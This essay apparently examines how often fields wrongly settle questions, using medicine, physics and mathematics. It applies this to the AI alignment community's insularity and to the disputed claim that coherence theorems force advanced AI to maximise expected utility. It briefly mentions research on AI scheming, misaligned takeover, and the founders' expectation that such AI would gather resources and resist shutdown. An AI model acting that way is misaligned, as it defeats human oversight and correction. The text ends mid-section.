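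"True" here means that specialists still accepted the conclusion in 2000, so the study can't detect mistakes those specialists shared. This limitation may matter, because after 20 years conclusions from studies without randomisation had survived about as often as conclusions from randomised trials (87 per cent against 85 per cent). The weaker method may have been just as reliable in this field, or some conclusions may have lasted because nobody tested them again.

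### The denominator problem

*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports Prasad's result that 40 per cent of the articles re-examining an established practice found evidence for reversing it. Researchers don't choose practices to retest at random, so this doesn't show that 40 per cent of medical practice is wrong. A trial costs a lot of money, and few people will pay for one unless they have some doubt about the answer.

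Suppose that doctors accept 1,000 practices. They have doubts about 100 of them, run trials of those 100, and find that 40 do not work. The reversal rate among retests is 40 per cent. The rate among all 1,000 depends on the 900 that nobody retested:

| Share of the 900 untested practices that don't work | Number that don't work, out of all 1,000 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 + 9 = 49 | 4.9% |
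| 5% | 40 + 45 = 85 | 8.5% |
| 20% | 40 + 180 = 220 | 22% |
| 40% | 40 + 360 = 400 | 40% |

In general, if a field retests a share *s* of its accepted claims and a fraction *r* of those fail, and if a fraction *u* of the others would fail, then:

overall rate = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Counts of reversals give *r*, but nobody knows *u*, and when *s* is small, the overall rate depends almost entirely on *u*. If a tenth of the claims are retested, as in the example, and 40 per cent of those are reversed, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4 to 94 per cent.

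If doctors' doubts are any guide, *u* should be well below *r*, and the true rate for medicine is probably far lower than 40 per cent. But many untested practices lack strong evidence. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11 per cent of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence, and 48 per cent on the lowest. Journal editors may also prefer a trial that overturns a familiar treatment to one that supports it, which would raise *r* without making any more treatments useless.

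In some fields the bias could be in the opposite direction. If doubting a central claim makes a researcher look ignorant, people will challenge minor claims and leave the central ones alone. The field could then have a low reversal rate because nobody had examined the claims that most needed examining.

### Overconfidence about physical constants

Physics allows a cleaner test because physicists state how uncertain they are. When they publish a value for a constant such as the speed of light, they attach an error bar, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Later, much more precise measurements show how often these ranges contained the true value. Physicists also keep measuring constants whose values they already accept, so this test depends less on someone having doubted the answer.

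*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) made this comparison. About 2 per cent of values should fall outside a 98 per cent range, but 7 per cent of 306 estimates of the properties of subatomic particles did. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and other fields. Bailey compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, which did not require knowing the true value. If errors followed the usual bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The actual share was 7.8 per cent for seven important physical constants and 2 per cent for medical research.

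The measurements were not fully independent either. Physics results agreed more closely when they were published around the same time, which other researchers have called a bandwagon effect. Between 1935 and 1941, for example, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Physicists may have searched harder for mistakes when a result looked odd, and stopped when it matched the accepted one. Bailey notes that shared methods could produce the same pattern.

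Bailey also included comparisons in which laboratories measured the same sample without knowing each other's results, and 12 per cent of pairs differed by more than five times their uncertainty. Some of these measurements were routine work by commercial laboratories, so the figure isn't a fair comparison with the best physics, but it suggests how much disagreement can appear when nobody knows the expected answer.

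These errors were usually tiny. The mistake about the speed of light was 0.006 per cent, which would have affected hardly any use of the number. A surprising result can also be the wrong one. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for the strength of gravity that differed from the accepted one by 50 times the uncertainty, and after eight years the cause turned out to be a false assumption about the team's own equipment. The studies show that experts in a very careful field were too sure of their answers, even though the answers were nearly right. Nobody can run this check on a field that argues from premises without measuring anything, because it publishes no error bars.

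### Does the history of science give reasons for pessimism?

Philosophers have argued about a much larger version of this question. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed about a dozen theories that explained or predicted a good deal but that scientists later rejected, including phlogiston, caloric and the ether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light. Laudan was arguing against the inference that a successful theory must be roughly true. Other philosophers used his list to support a forecast, known as the pessimistic induction, that most of today's successful theories will probably prove false because most past ones did.

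Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones that do not. He did not count them, and he chose his examples to make a point, so his list cannot show how often successful theories fail. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi later drew a random sample of theories from reference works and found that scientists still accepted most of them. A random sample is fairer than a hand-picked list, but reference works may leave out theories that failed and were forgotten.

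Kyle Stanford gave the pessimists a better argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often reason by elimination, ruling out every rival they can think of and accepting what is left. This works only if the right answer is among the candidates. Stanford examined nineteenth-century theories of inheritance to show how often it wasn't. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive cells. In Stanford's account, Darwin never seriously considered, and so never rejected on the evidence, the idea that a parent and child might be alike because both had developed from the same inherited material.

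Peter Vickers replied to the pessimists in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He accepts that scientists have abandoned many theories but argues that some claims are now safe, for example that the Sun is a star. He judges a claim by how widely scientists agree on it, because outsiders usually can't assess the evidence themselves. He counts a claim as safe if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would state the claim without hedging. Vickers thinks scientists are so inclined to disagree that a community like this will agree so widely only when the evidence is overwhelming. He also argues that no claim that passed this test has ever been overturned.

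Continental drift looks like a counterexample, since geologists are said to have dismissed it for decades before accepting it in the 1960s. Vickers answers that the strongest opposition was in North America and that geologists elsewhere were more divided, so the world's geologists never reached 95 per cent agreement against it. This answer is plausible, but it depends heavily on who counts as part of the community. An American geologist in 1940 might have thought that nearly every competent colleague rejected drift.

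Stanford has since argued that modern science may be worse than older science at producing new alternatives, because researchers now depend on grants and peer review, which favour safe projects. If so, 95 per cent agreement is weaker evidence than Vickers believes. His test still seems reasonable for claims that many kinds of observation support, such as the one about the Sun. It is less reassuring for deep theories. Vickers himself treats fundamental physics as a special case, because two very different theories can make the same successful predictions.

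A small field can easily meet some of these conditions. In a field of twenty people, 95 per cent agreement means at most one dissenter, which is not unusual when people who reject the founding assumptions leave or never join. A dozen researchers living in six countries can count as international. Diversity is harder, because newcomers to a small field often learn it from the same few teachers. A small field cannot meet the size condition on its own, but if economists, statisticians and philosophers have all examined an argument it relies on, their agreement can make up for its size.

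A claim that fails the test may still be true, but its field then resembles phlogiston chemistry, whose practitioners also formed a small community by modern standards. Laudan's list of successful theories that were later rejected is therefore more relevant to small fields than to, say, modern cell biology.

### Conjectures in mathematics

None of this applies directly to a proof, which can be sound even if only one person has read it. But mathematicians also hold strong beliefs about statements that nobody has proved. In 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). So many were settled at once that the outcomes could be counted. These counts are about the closest available evidence on how well experts judge a theoretical question before anyone can check the answer.

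People usually count counterexamples. Many conjectures say that every object of some kind has a certain property, and a single object without it refutes them. In August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by counterexample. Counterexamples made up a much smaller share of the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78, or 21 per cent.

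A counterexample overturns a belief only if mathematicians had expected the general statement to hold, and with many open problems they had no firm view or expected it to fail. So if counterexamples settle a fifth of problems, it doesn't follow that a fifth of widely held conjectures are false. Suppose that counterexamples settle 20 problems out of 100 and that none of the 80 proofs surprised mathematicians. If they had believed the general statement every time, they were wrong about 20 problems. If they had expected half of the counterexamples, they were wrong about 10. A count of counterexamples doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

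Even the idea of a counterexample is less clear than it sounds. Gowers gives the example of Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that for every number *N*, some odd number larger than *N* is not the sum of three primes. Vinogradov found an *N* for which this is false, so formally he found a counterexample to the opposite claim, but everyone calls his result a theorem.

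The denominator problem applies here too, because the 372 problems in the release are only the ones OpenAI's model solved, out of about 4,000 it attempted. The 78 counterexamples are about 2 per cent of all the attempted problems. If false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, they will make up a smaller share of the unsolved problems than of the solved ones, but if they are harder, because the counterexamples are huge or strange, the share will be larger.

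The Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, which most number theorists believed, turned out to be true a month later. Researchers had built on both while saying openly that they were unproved. The mathematical record therefore measures how good experts' guesses are when they know they are guessing. It doesn't measure how often a field is wrong about something it no longer regards as a guess.

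### No rate for small or theoretical fields

Nobody appears to have measured how often small fields, or theoretical fields outside mathematics, reverse the answers they have settled on. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* notes that there is little empirical evidence even of how much disagreement exists in science, or where it is most common.

The closest substitute for a direct measurement is Danchev and colleagues' study of claims about drugs and genes. It avoided the usual selection bias because nobody had picked the claims for being doubtful. But most of the claims had appeared in only one paper, so they were far from settled.

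A reliable estimate would need a later verdict on each closed question, independent of the people who closed it. Medicine can get such verdicts from trials and physics from better instruments, but a theoretical field often has only further arguments.

The available figures support only a very rough starting estimate of the chance that a claim in such a field is wrong. Anything from a few per cent to about 40 per cent would be defensible, depending on whether the claim seems more like a trusted medical practice or a doubtful one. Because that range is so wide, a reader who wants to know whether a particular assumption is sound will learn much more from the arguments for it.

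## How does the alignment community come to treat a claim as settled?

The founders of AI alignment could not test most of their assumptions when they adopted them. Whether the rest of the field then checked the arguments or took them on trust depended partly on the field's size, whom its members talked to and how newcomers learned its accepted views.

### A small field that is growing fast

The latest detailed headcount, from September 2025, put AI safety at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people. The field is wider than alignment and also includes policy work on dangerous AI. Roughly 600 did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. A similar estimate for 2022 was about 400, of whom 300 were technical.

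These figures are rough. They cover organisations known for AI safety work, so they miss people who do similar work under another name at universities or companies. Readers also noted that the list left out many Chinese groups and counted whole institutes where only some staff work on the subject. The total is probably too low, but the field is tiny compared with the industry it studies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the AI companies' staffing and wrote that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

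The field is also growing very quickly. Most newcomers enter through fellowships, short programmes in which a junior researcher works with an experienced mentor. One estimate in spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete a technical fellowship that year, about twice the headcount of the whole field in 2025. If even half stay, that year's arrivals will make up about half of the field. As the cascade model showed, such growth makes a community's agreement more reliable only if the newcomers bring evidence or arguments of their own.

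The field's audience has grown even faster. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) writes that the risk of AI destroying humanity was "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" (the people around LessWrong) and that everyone is now discussing it. When a young researcher announced his resignation from Anthropic that September, his post drew 159 million views. Many people are therefore hearing the community's conclusions for the first time, and few of them will read the arguments.

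### How far the community keeps to itself

The largest study of the field's insularity, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looks at who writes papers with whom. It compares AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals mainly with present harms such as biased or unaccountable automated decisions. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025.

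One study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. For every collaboration between the fields, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, only about half of collaborations would stay within one group.

The boundary between the two fields is less sharp than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The reported percentages are consistent with a calculation that used only two groups, which apparently put each of these authors in one group or left them out. Treating them differently could have changed the result noticeably.

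Another of the study's findings is only weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups, and the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of those chains. (In their abstract they attribute this to 5 per cent of papers, but they calculated it for authors.) When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" randomly among the same people, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so a few prolific authors would hold this network together however people were labelled. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

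The study leaves out preprints, journals, company reports and forum posts, where a lot of alignment work appears. It also measures how far safety researchers are from AI ethics, not from machine learning in general. Most of the twelve conferences cover machine learning or language technology broadly, so many of the safety researchers in the study already publish among mainstream colleagues. People who write only for the forums are probably more isolated, but they don't appear in the data.

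For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) could download AI ethics papers from the proceedings of that field's two main conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so they gathered 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers from a list of laboratories and individual researchers. They left out blog posts. The two fields shared several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so a lack of common topics doesn't fully explain why they keep apart.

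Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives several reasons why safety researchers avoid academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked reviewers do it unpaid and some hand the job to a chatbot. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons he usually heard from researchers outside universities: that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

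Krueger recalls that until recently most academics also dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Because outsiders would not take the field seriously, it had little choice but to review its own work.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also one of the biggest funders of AI safety. This funding would more likely lead it to go easy on the field than to exaggerate its faults, so its criticisms are somewhat more credible.

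### How a claim becomes a premise

*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Researchers writing in the issue described AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where its members form and pass on beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They also imagined a typical recruit, a computer science student who joins a university club, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), follows the forums, and eventually takes a job building language models. Their account shows how a belief could spread through the field, whether or not it is true.

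The student's reading list matters because people tend to learn a field's premises before they know enough to question them. Many prominent alignment researchers told Transformer or have written elsewhere that they joined because of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and mention his essays and his long novel about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. Yudkowsky and Bostrom played a role like that of the review articles in Greenberg's study of β amyloid, which lay on nearly every path through the literature. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom set out their arguments at length, so a careful reader can examine their reasoning. This was harder with a citation to a review that contained no data.

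Forum rules affect which arguments newcomers see. On LessWrong, readers vote on posts and comments, and votes count for more when they come from people who have earned many votes themselves. Writers whom the regulars already admire therefore have more influence over what appears near the top. Readers can also vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, which gives a well-argued dissent a better chance of being seen. But an agreement vote shows only which side someone is on, and in Assaad's simulations, groups that shared only this information generally did worse than groups that shared nothing.

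LessWrong's offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. According to Transformer, writers must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. The rule keeps out a lot of poor material, and Transformer credits both forums with detailed, quick and good-faith discussions that are rare in academic venues. But people who reject the members' premises probably find it harder to earn that trust.

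Fellowships pass on research agendas as well as skills. The mentor usually sets the topic, and the fellow has perhaps eight to twelve weeks to produce something that will impress an employer. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four programmes in late 2026 and compares each one to a bet, because it shows what a senior researcher thinks is worth pursuing. Applicants can choose among these projects but have little say in which ones are offered. Applications to MATS, one of the best-known programmes, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares its admission rate to Harvard's. With so much competition, applicants have good reason to show that they already think like the people selecting them.

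Much of the money for alignment research comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Donors in the same circle also pay for MATS and other training programmes. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so a researcher whom these donors turn down may have few other places to apply.

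A funder can help close a question without taking a position on it, as happened when funding for neural networks dried up after *Perceptrons*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks something similar explains the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. He called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But researchers may simply have found the work promising. The field can also change direction. Around the time of Transformer's report, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its work in this area.

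Researchers, company staff and grantmakers in the San Francisco Bay Area are often friends, former colleagues, housemates or couples. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous new AI models are, has hired from both the companies that build these models and the organisations that fund the field. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. Close ties also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

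People risk mistaking repeated agreement among friends for independent confirmation. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who raised this concern about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They wrote that "a small set of overlapping authors" produced most of the papers, and that authors worried about dangerous AI might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They compared the situation to experiments in the 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. They wanted better evidence because they took the danger of scheming seriously. Their concern fits Danchev's finding that two papers on the same claim agreed more often when they shared an author.

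### Who has checked the arguments?

These channels would do little harm if people regularly worked through the arguments themselves. The best evidence on whether they do is *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024 and published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Eight of the 17 thought the field was too insular, and four said many of its members did not think enough for themselves. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

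Another, Alex Turner, worried about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. If they were wrong, almost everyone else would be too. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that the consequences had grown because governments had started listening to the field.

More recently, someone who spoke individually with about 75 people on five fellowships, most of them in AI governance, concluded that many fellows could not explain step by step, without appealing to authority, why advanced AI would be dangerous. Short deadlines left them little time to work it out, and admitting confusion on a competitive programme about AI risk was embarrassing, which discouraged the fellows who most needed to ask questions from asking them.

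This impression comes from informal chats, and nobody tested the fellows. Some may develop a better understanding later through their research. Deference is also not always a fault, since a chemist can do excellent work without asking why chemistry matters. But an alignment researcher who can't say what makes alignment hard may be unable to tell whether a project addresses the difficulty.

To decide how much weight to give the community's agreement, an outsider would need to know how many members have checked the argument themselves, but nobody knows this for any of alignment's main claims.

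### The case for a "settled-questions bin"

Some members of the community openly defend treating some questions as closed. In one LessWrong discussion, someone asked how likely AI was to have little impact on the world by 2100. A participant replied that the question belonged in "the settled-questions bin next to theism", and argued that intellectual progress requires places where people working at the frontier can take the basics for granted, even if the public still disputes them.

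This is essentially Kuhn's defence of normal science, and it is a good one. If a forum's members had to debate the existence of God or the importance of computers under every post, they would never get to anything difficult. The example has also held up well. AI systems have since solved dozens of open problems in mathematics, and the companies that build them have reached very high valuations. Time spent in the intervening years arguing about whether AI would matter could probably have been used better.

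The reply gave no argument about AI. Another reader, who agreed with its conclusion, strongly downvoted it for its tone and argued instead that AI had already had an enormous impact, and that more of the same would be enough to change the world. A newcomer can check that argument without trusting anybody, so it justifies closing the question much better than a comparison with theism does.

The participant who wanted the bin did not put every question in it. When asked whether standard machine learning methods might be enough to make AI safe, they called this "the core question", placed the difficulty of alignment on a continuous scale, and said their own estimate could move a long way in either direction. In that discussion at least, this hard question stayed open even though an easy one had been closed.

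The same reply was less convincing in its claim that LessWrong should reason better than the rest of the world because its members put so much effort into reasoning well. Effort probably helps, but physicists also work hard to avoid mistakes, and their measurements of the speed of light still clustered around wrong values. They discovered the error because better instruments became available.

### How much do alignment researchers disagree?

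The alignment community has had too many internal arguments to be merely repeating its founders' views. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length whether AI would improve itself suddenly or gradually. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued over much the same question with Paul Christiano, another of the field's leading figures. Anyone could read both debates.

The FAR.AI interviews also revealed more disagreement than the interviewer had expected:

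| Question | One view | The opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble the language models of 2023? | 7 said roughly yes | 4 said roughly no |
| Could a misaligned AI take over the world? | 7 accepted this story to some degree | 2 explicitly disagreed with it |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 thought it likely | 1 thought it unlikely |
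| Is it a good idea to campaign for a pause in AI development? | 1 was in favour | 3 were against |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every interview. They also can't be read as a poll. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement. On the other hand, nobody was available from MIRI, whose views many of the interviewees were criticising. Nobody appears to have surveyed the community on the same questions since.

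Everyone the interviewer approached already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI might threaten humanity's survival. They disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen and what to do about it. The interviews don't measure how many capable researchers looked at the founding arguments, found them unconvincing and went to work on something else. A field can lose its sceptics this way without anybody excluding them, and its remaining members may then overestimate how many informed people agree with them.

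Even within this sample, however, nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too heavily on long, abstract reasoning of the kind found in its founding texts, Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He agreed that this had changed, and said the best work was now empirical.

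## Was it proved that advanced AI must maximise expected utility?

No theorem shows that advanced AI must maximise expected utility, although alignment researchers wrote for years that several did. The claim was partly about mathematics, unlike most of the field's founding claims, so anyone could check it by looking up the theorems.

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every possible outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. If it values three outcomes at 0, 6 and 10, it would take a certain 6 over a coin toss between 0 and 10, which is worth 5. The claim that advanced AI must choose this way mattered because many of the founders expected such an AI to gather resources and resist shutdown, almost whatever it valued.

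### The argument as alignment researchers used it

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro seems to have brought the argument into the field in 2007. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that covers alignment, repeats one of his illustrations. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. Researchers generalised from cases like this to what they called the coherence argument:

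1. There are theorems which show that if an agent does not act as if it were maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

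In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) lists fourteen papers, posts and web pages that cite coherence theorems. One is Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which describes a large family of theorems that all point to the same conclusion: "All roads lead to Rome." In a later conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that utility had "a dozen mathematical spotlights" pointing at it. He also said that people who remained unconvinced "did not even do as many homework problems as I did", the kind of remark that is typical when a question is considered closed.

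### The first doubts

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted that the theorems existed but argued that the conclusion predicted nothing. For any behaviour, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to every other history. The agent maximises this function perfectly. Even a robot that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximiser, though it is harmless. To conclude that an AI will be dangerous, one must also assume that it cares about outcomes in the world, which the theorems don't show.

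In an early reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called this argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace developed a fuller answer in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agreed that coherence rules out no behaviour but argued that it can still make some behaviour more likely, because an agent has internal preferences as well as observable behaviour.

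Grace imagined an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more for a version with morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices. But if the assistant really wants the user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and less wasteful competitors may replace it. Grace thought these pressures would usually make an agent pursue its goals more consistently.

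Grace was careful not to overstate this pressure. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she was the main author, lists the conditions an agent must meet before it reforms itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for the problem to matter, be motivated by that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. According to the page, the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace also pointed out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

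Shah and Grace disagreed about what followed from the first premise, but neither questioned the premise. Both their posts are among the fourteen sources on Thornley's list.

### What the theorems require

Thornley's criticism was simple: no theorem on the usual list states the first premise. The best known is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it has four axioms:

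- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity. An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

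An agent's preferences fit some expected utility function if, and only if, they satisfy all four. The theorem doesn't mention losses or dominated strategies, so it gives no reason to think that an agent which breaks an axiom will suffer for it. The other theorems fall short in different ways:

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | Another set of axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility. | It doesn't mention losses. |
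| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets that are sure to lose. | They restrict beliefs, not preferences. |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities. | It covers only beliefs. |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. | It assumes complete and transitive preferences. |

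The last comes closest, but it assumes part of what the coherence argument needs to prove. The mathematicians had stated completeness as an assumption, much as complexity theorists did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Alignment writers left this assumption out when they summarised the results, just as readers of *Perceptrons* had forgotten the limits of its theorems.

### The money pump

Completeness rules out one of the two ways of having no preference, though it sounds harmless because an agent faced with two options has to do something. The kind it allows is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two identical pots of ten dollars will want whichever one gains a dollar. But if they have to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album and can't say which is better, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential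 gap, and it is the kind that completeness excludes.

To show that AI systems would avoid such gaps, we would need an argument that gaps make an agent worse off. The usual candidate is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it started with. In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one that works on agents with gaps. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between each of them and B.

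1. The agent has A and can trade it for B. It has no preference, so it may accept.
2. It can now trade B for A−. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.
3. It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A. It has lost a dollar for nothing.

An agent that considers A and B equally good is safe from this. Since it prefers A to A−, it must also prefer B to A−, so it refuses the second trade, of B for A−.

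But the agent with a gap is permitted to make both trades, not required to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it must then refuse A−, so it keeps the album and loses nothing. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to the album.

The rule never forces a bad choice in a longer series of trades if the agent can plan ahead. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would hurt the agent only if it forbade B for being worse than A, and C were even worse than B. Both would then be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw the trades would have kept A at the start. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance what trades it will face, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier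 ones.

Thornley had to amend the rule after a reader found a problem. Suppose an agent turns down a modest prize for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. The original rule could stop the agent from then accepting a slightly smaller version of the prize, even if that would be better than what it has. The amended rule applies only when the agent has learned nothing relevant since it turned the first option down.

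### What the critics said

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the title. He said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem obviously has to do with coherence, and that Thornley might as well say there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions don't always hold. He also doubted that many of the people Thornley quoted believed every advanced AI must maximise expected utility. Completeness seemed reasonable to him, and he asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system without it.

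Thornley replied that people could call whatever they liked a "coherence theorem", but the first premise would still be false. He was also attacking a weaker claim than Habryka supposed: that every agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The rule is a counterexample to that claim. Habryka was right that the title was easy to misunderstand, but the passages Thornley collected do present the claim as established by theorems.

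Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing step. He wrote that whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He thought this would establish completeness, and that the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the argument. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses the trade that would leave it worse off. Yudkowsky then compared such an agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that one can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete.

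A better objection is that Thornley's rule makes an agent's choice depend on options it has already given up. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money pump arguments, holds that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, which would make the rule irrational. But his principle is about how an agent ought to choose, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI will do. An AI that can remember past offers can follow the rule even if doing so is irrational. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they can't support the coherence argument without it.

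Another reader suggested that an agent following the rule would look to an observer as if its preferences were complete. Thornley replied with a counterexample in which the agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses an improved version of B. An agent with complete preferences that made the first two trades willingly would have to be indifferent between A and B, so it would take the improved B. But Thornley conceded that the rule leaves the agent less freedom as it makes more choices. After enough choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

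### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, questioned completeness before Thornley did. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee that acts only when every member agrees, and suggested that such an agent should trade only for things it strictly prefers. Thornley found a flaw in this policy. An agent that has A and refuses to trade it for B may miss a later chance to trade B for an improved A.

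By 2023 Wentworth had partly changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences often has a reason to fill them. Suppose, for example, that A+ and B+ are improved versions of A and B, and that an agent is equally likely to hold A and be offered B+ for it, or to hold B and be offered A+ for it. The agent has no preference between the two options in either trade.

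| Plan | Half the time | Half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | A | B |
| Accept both trades | B+ | A+ |

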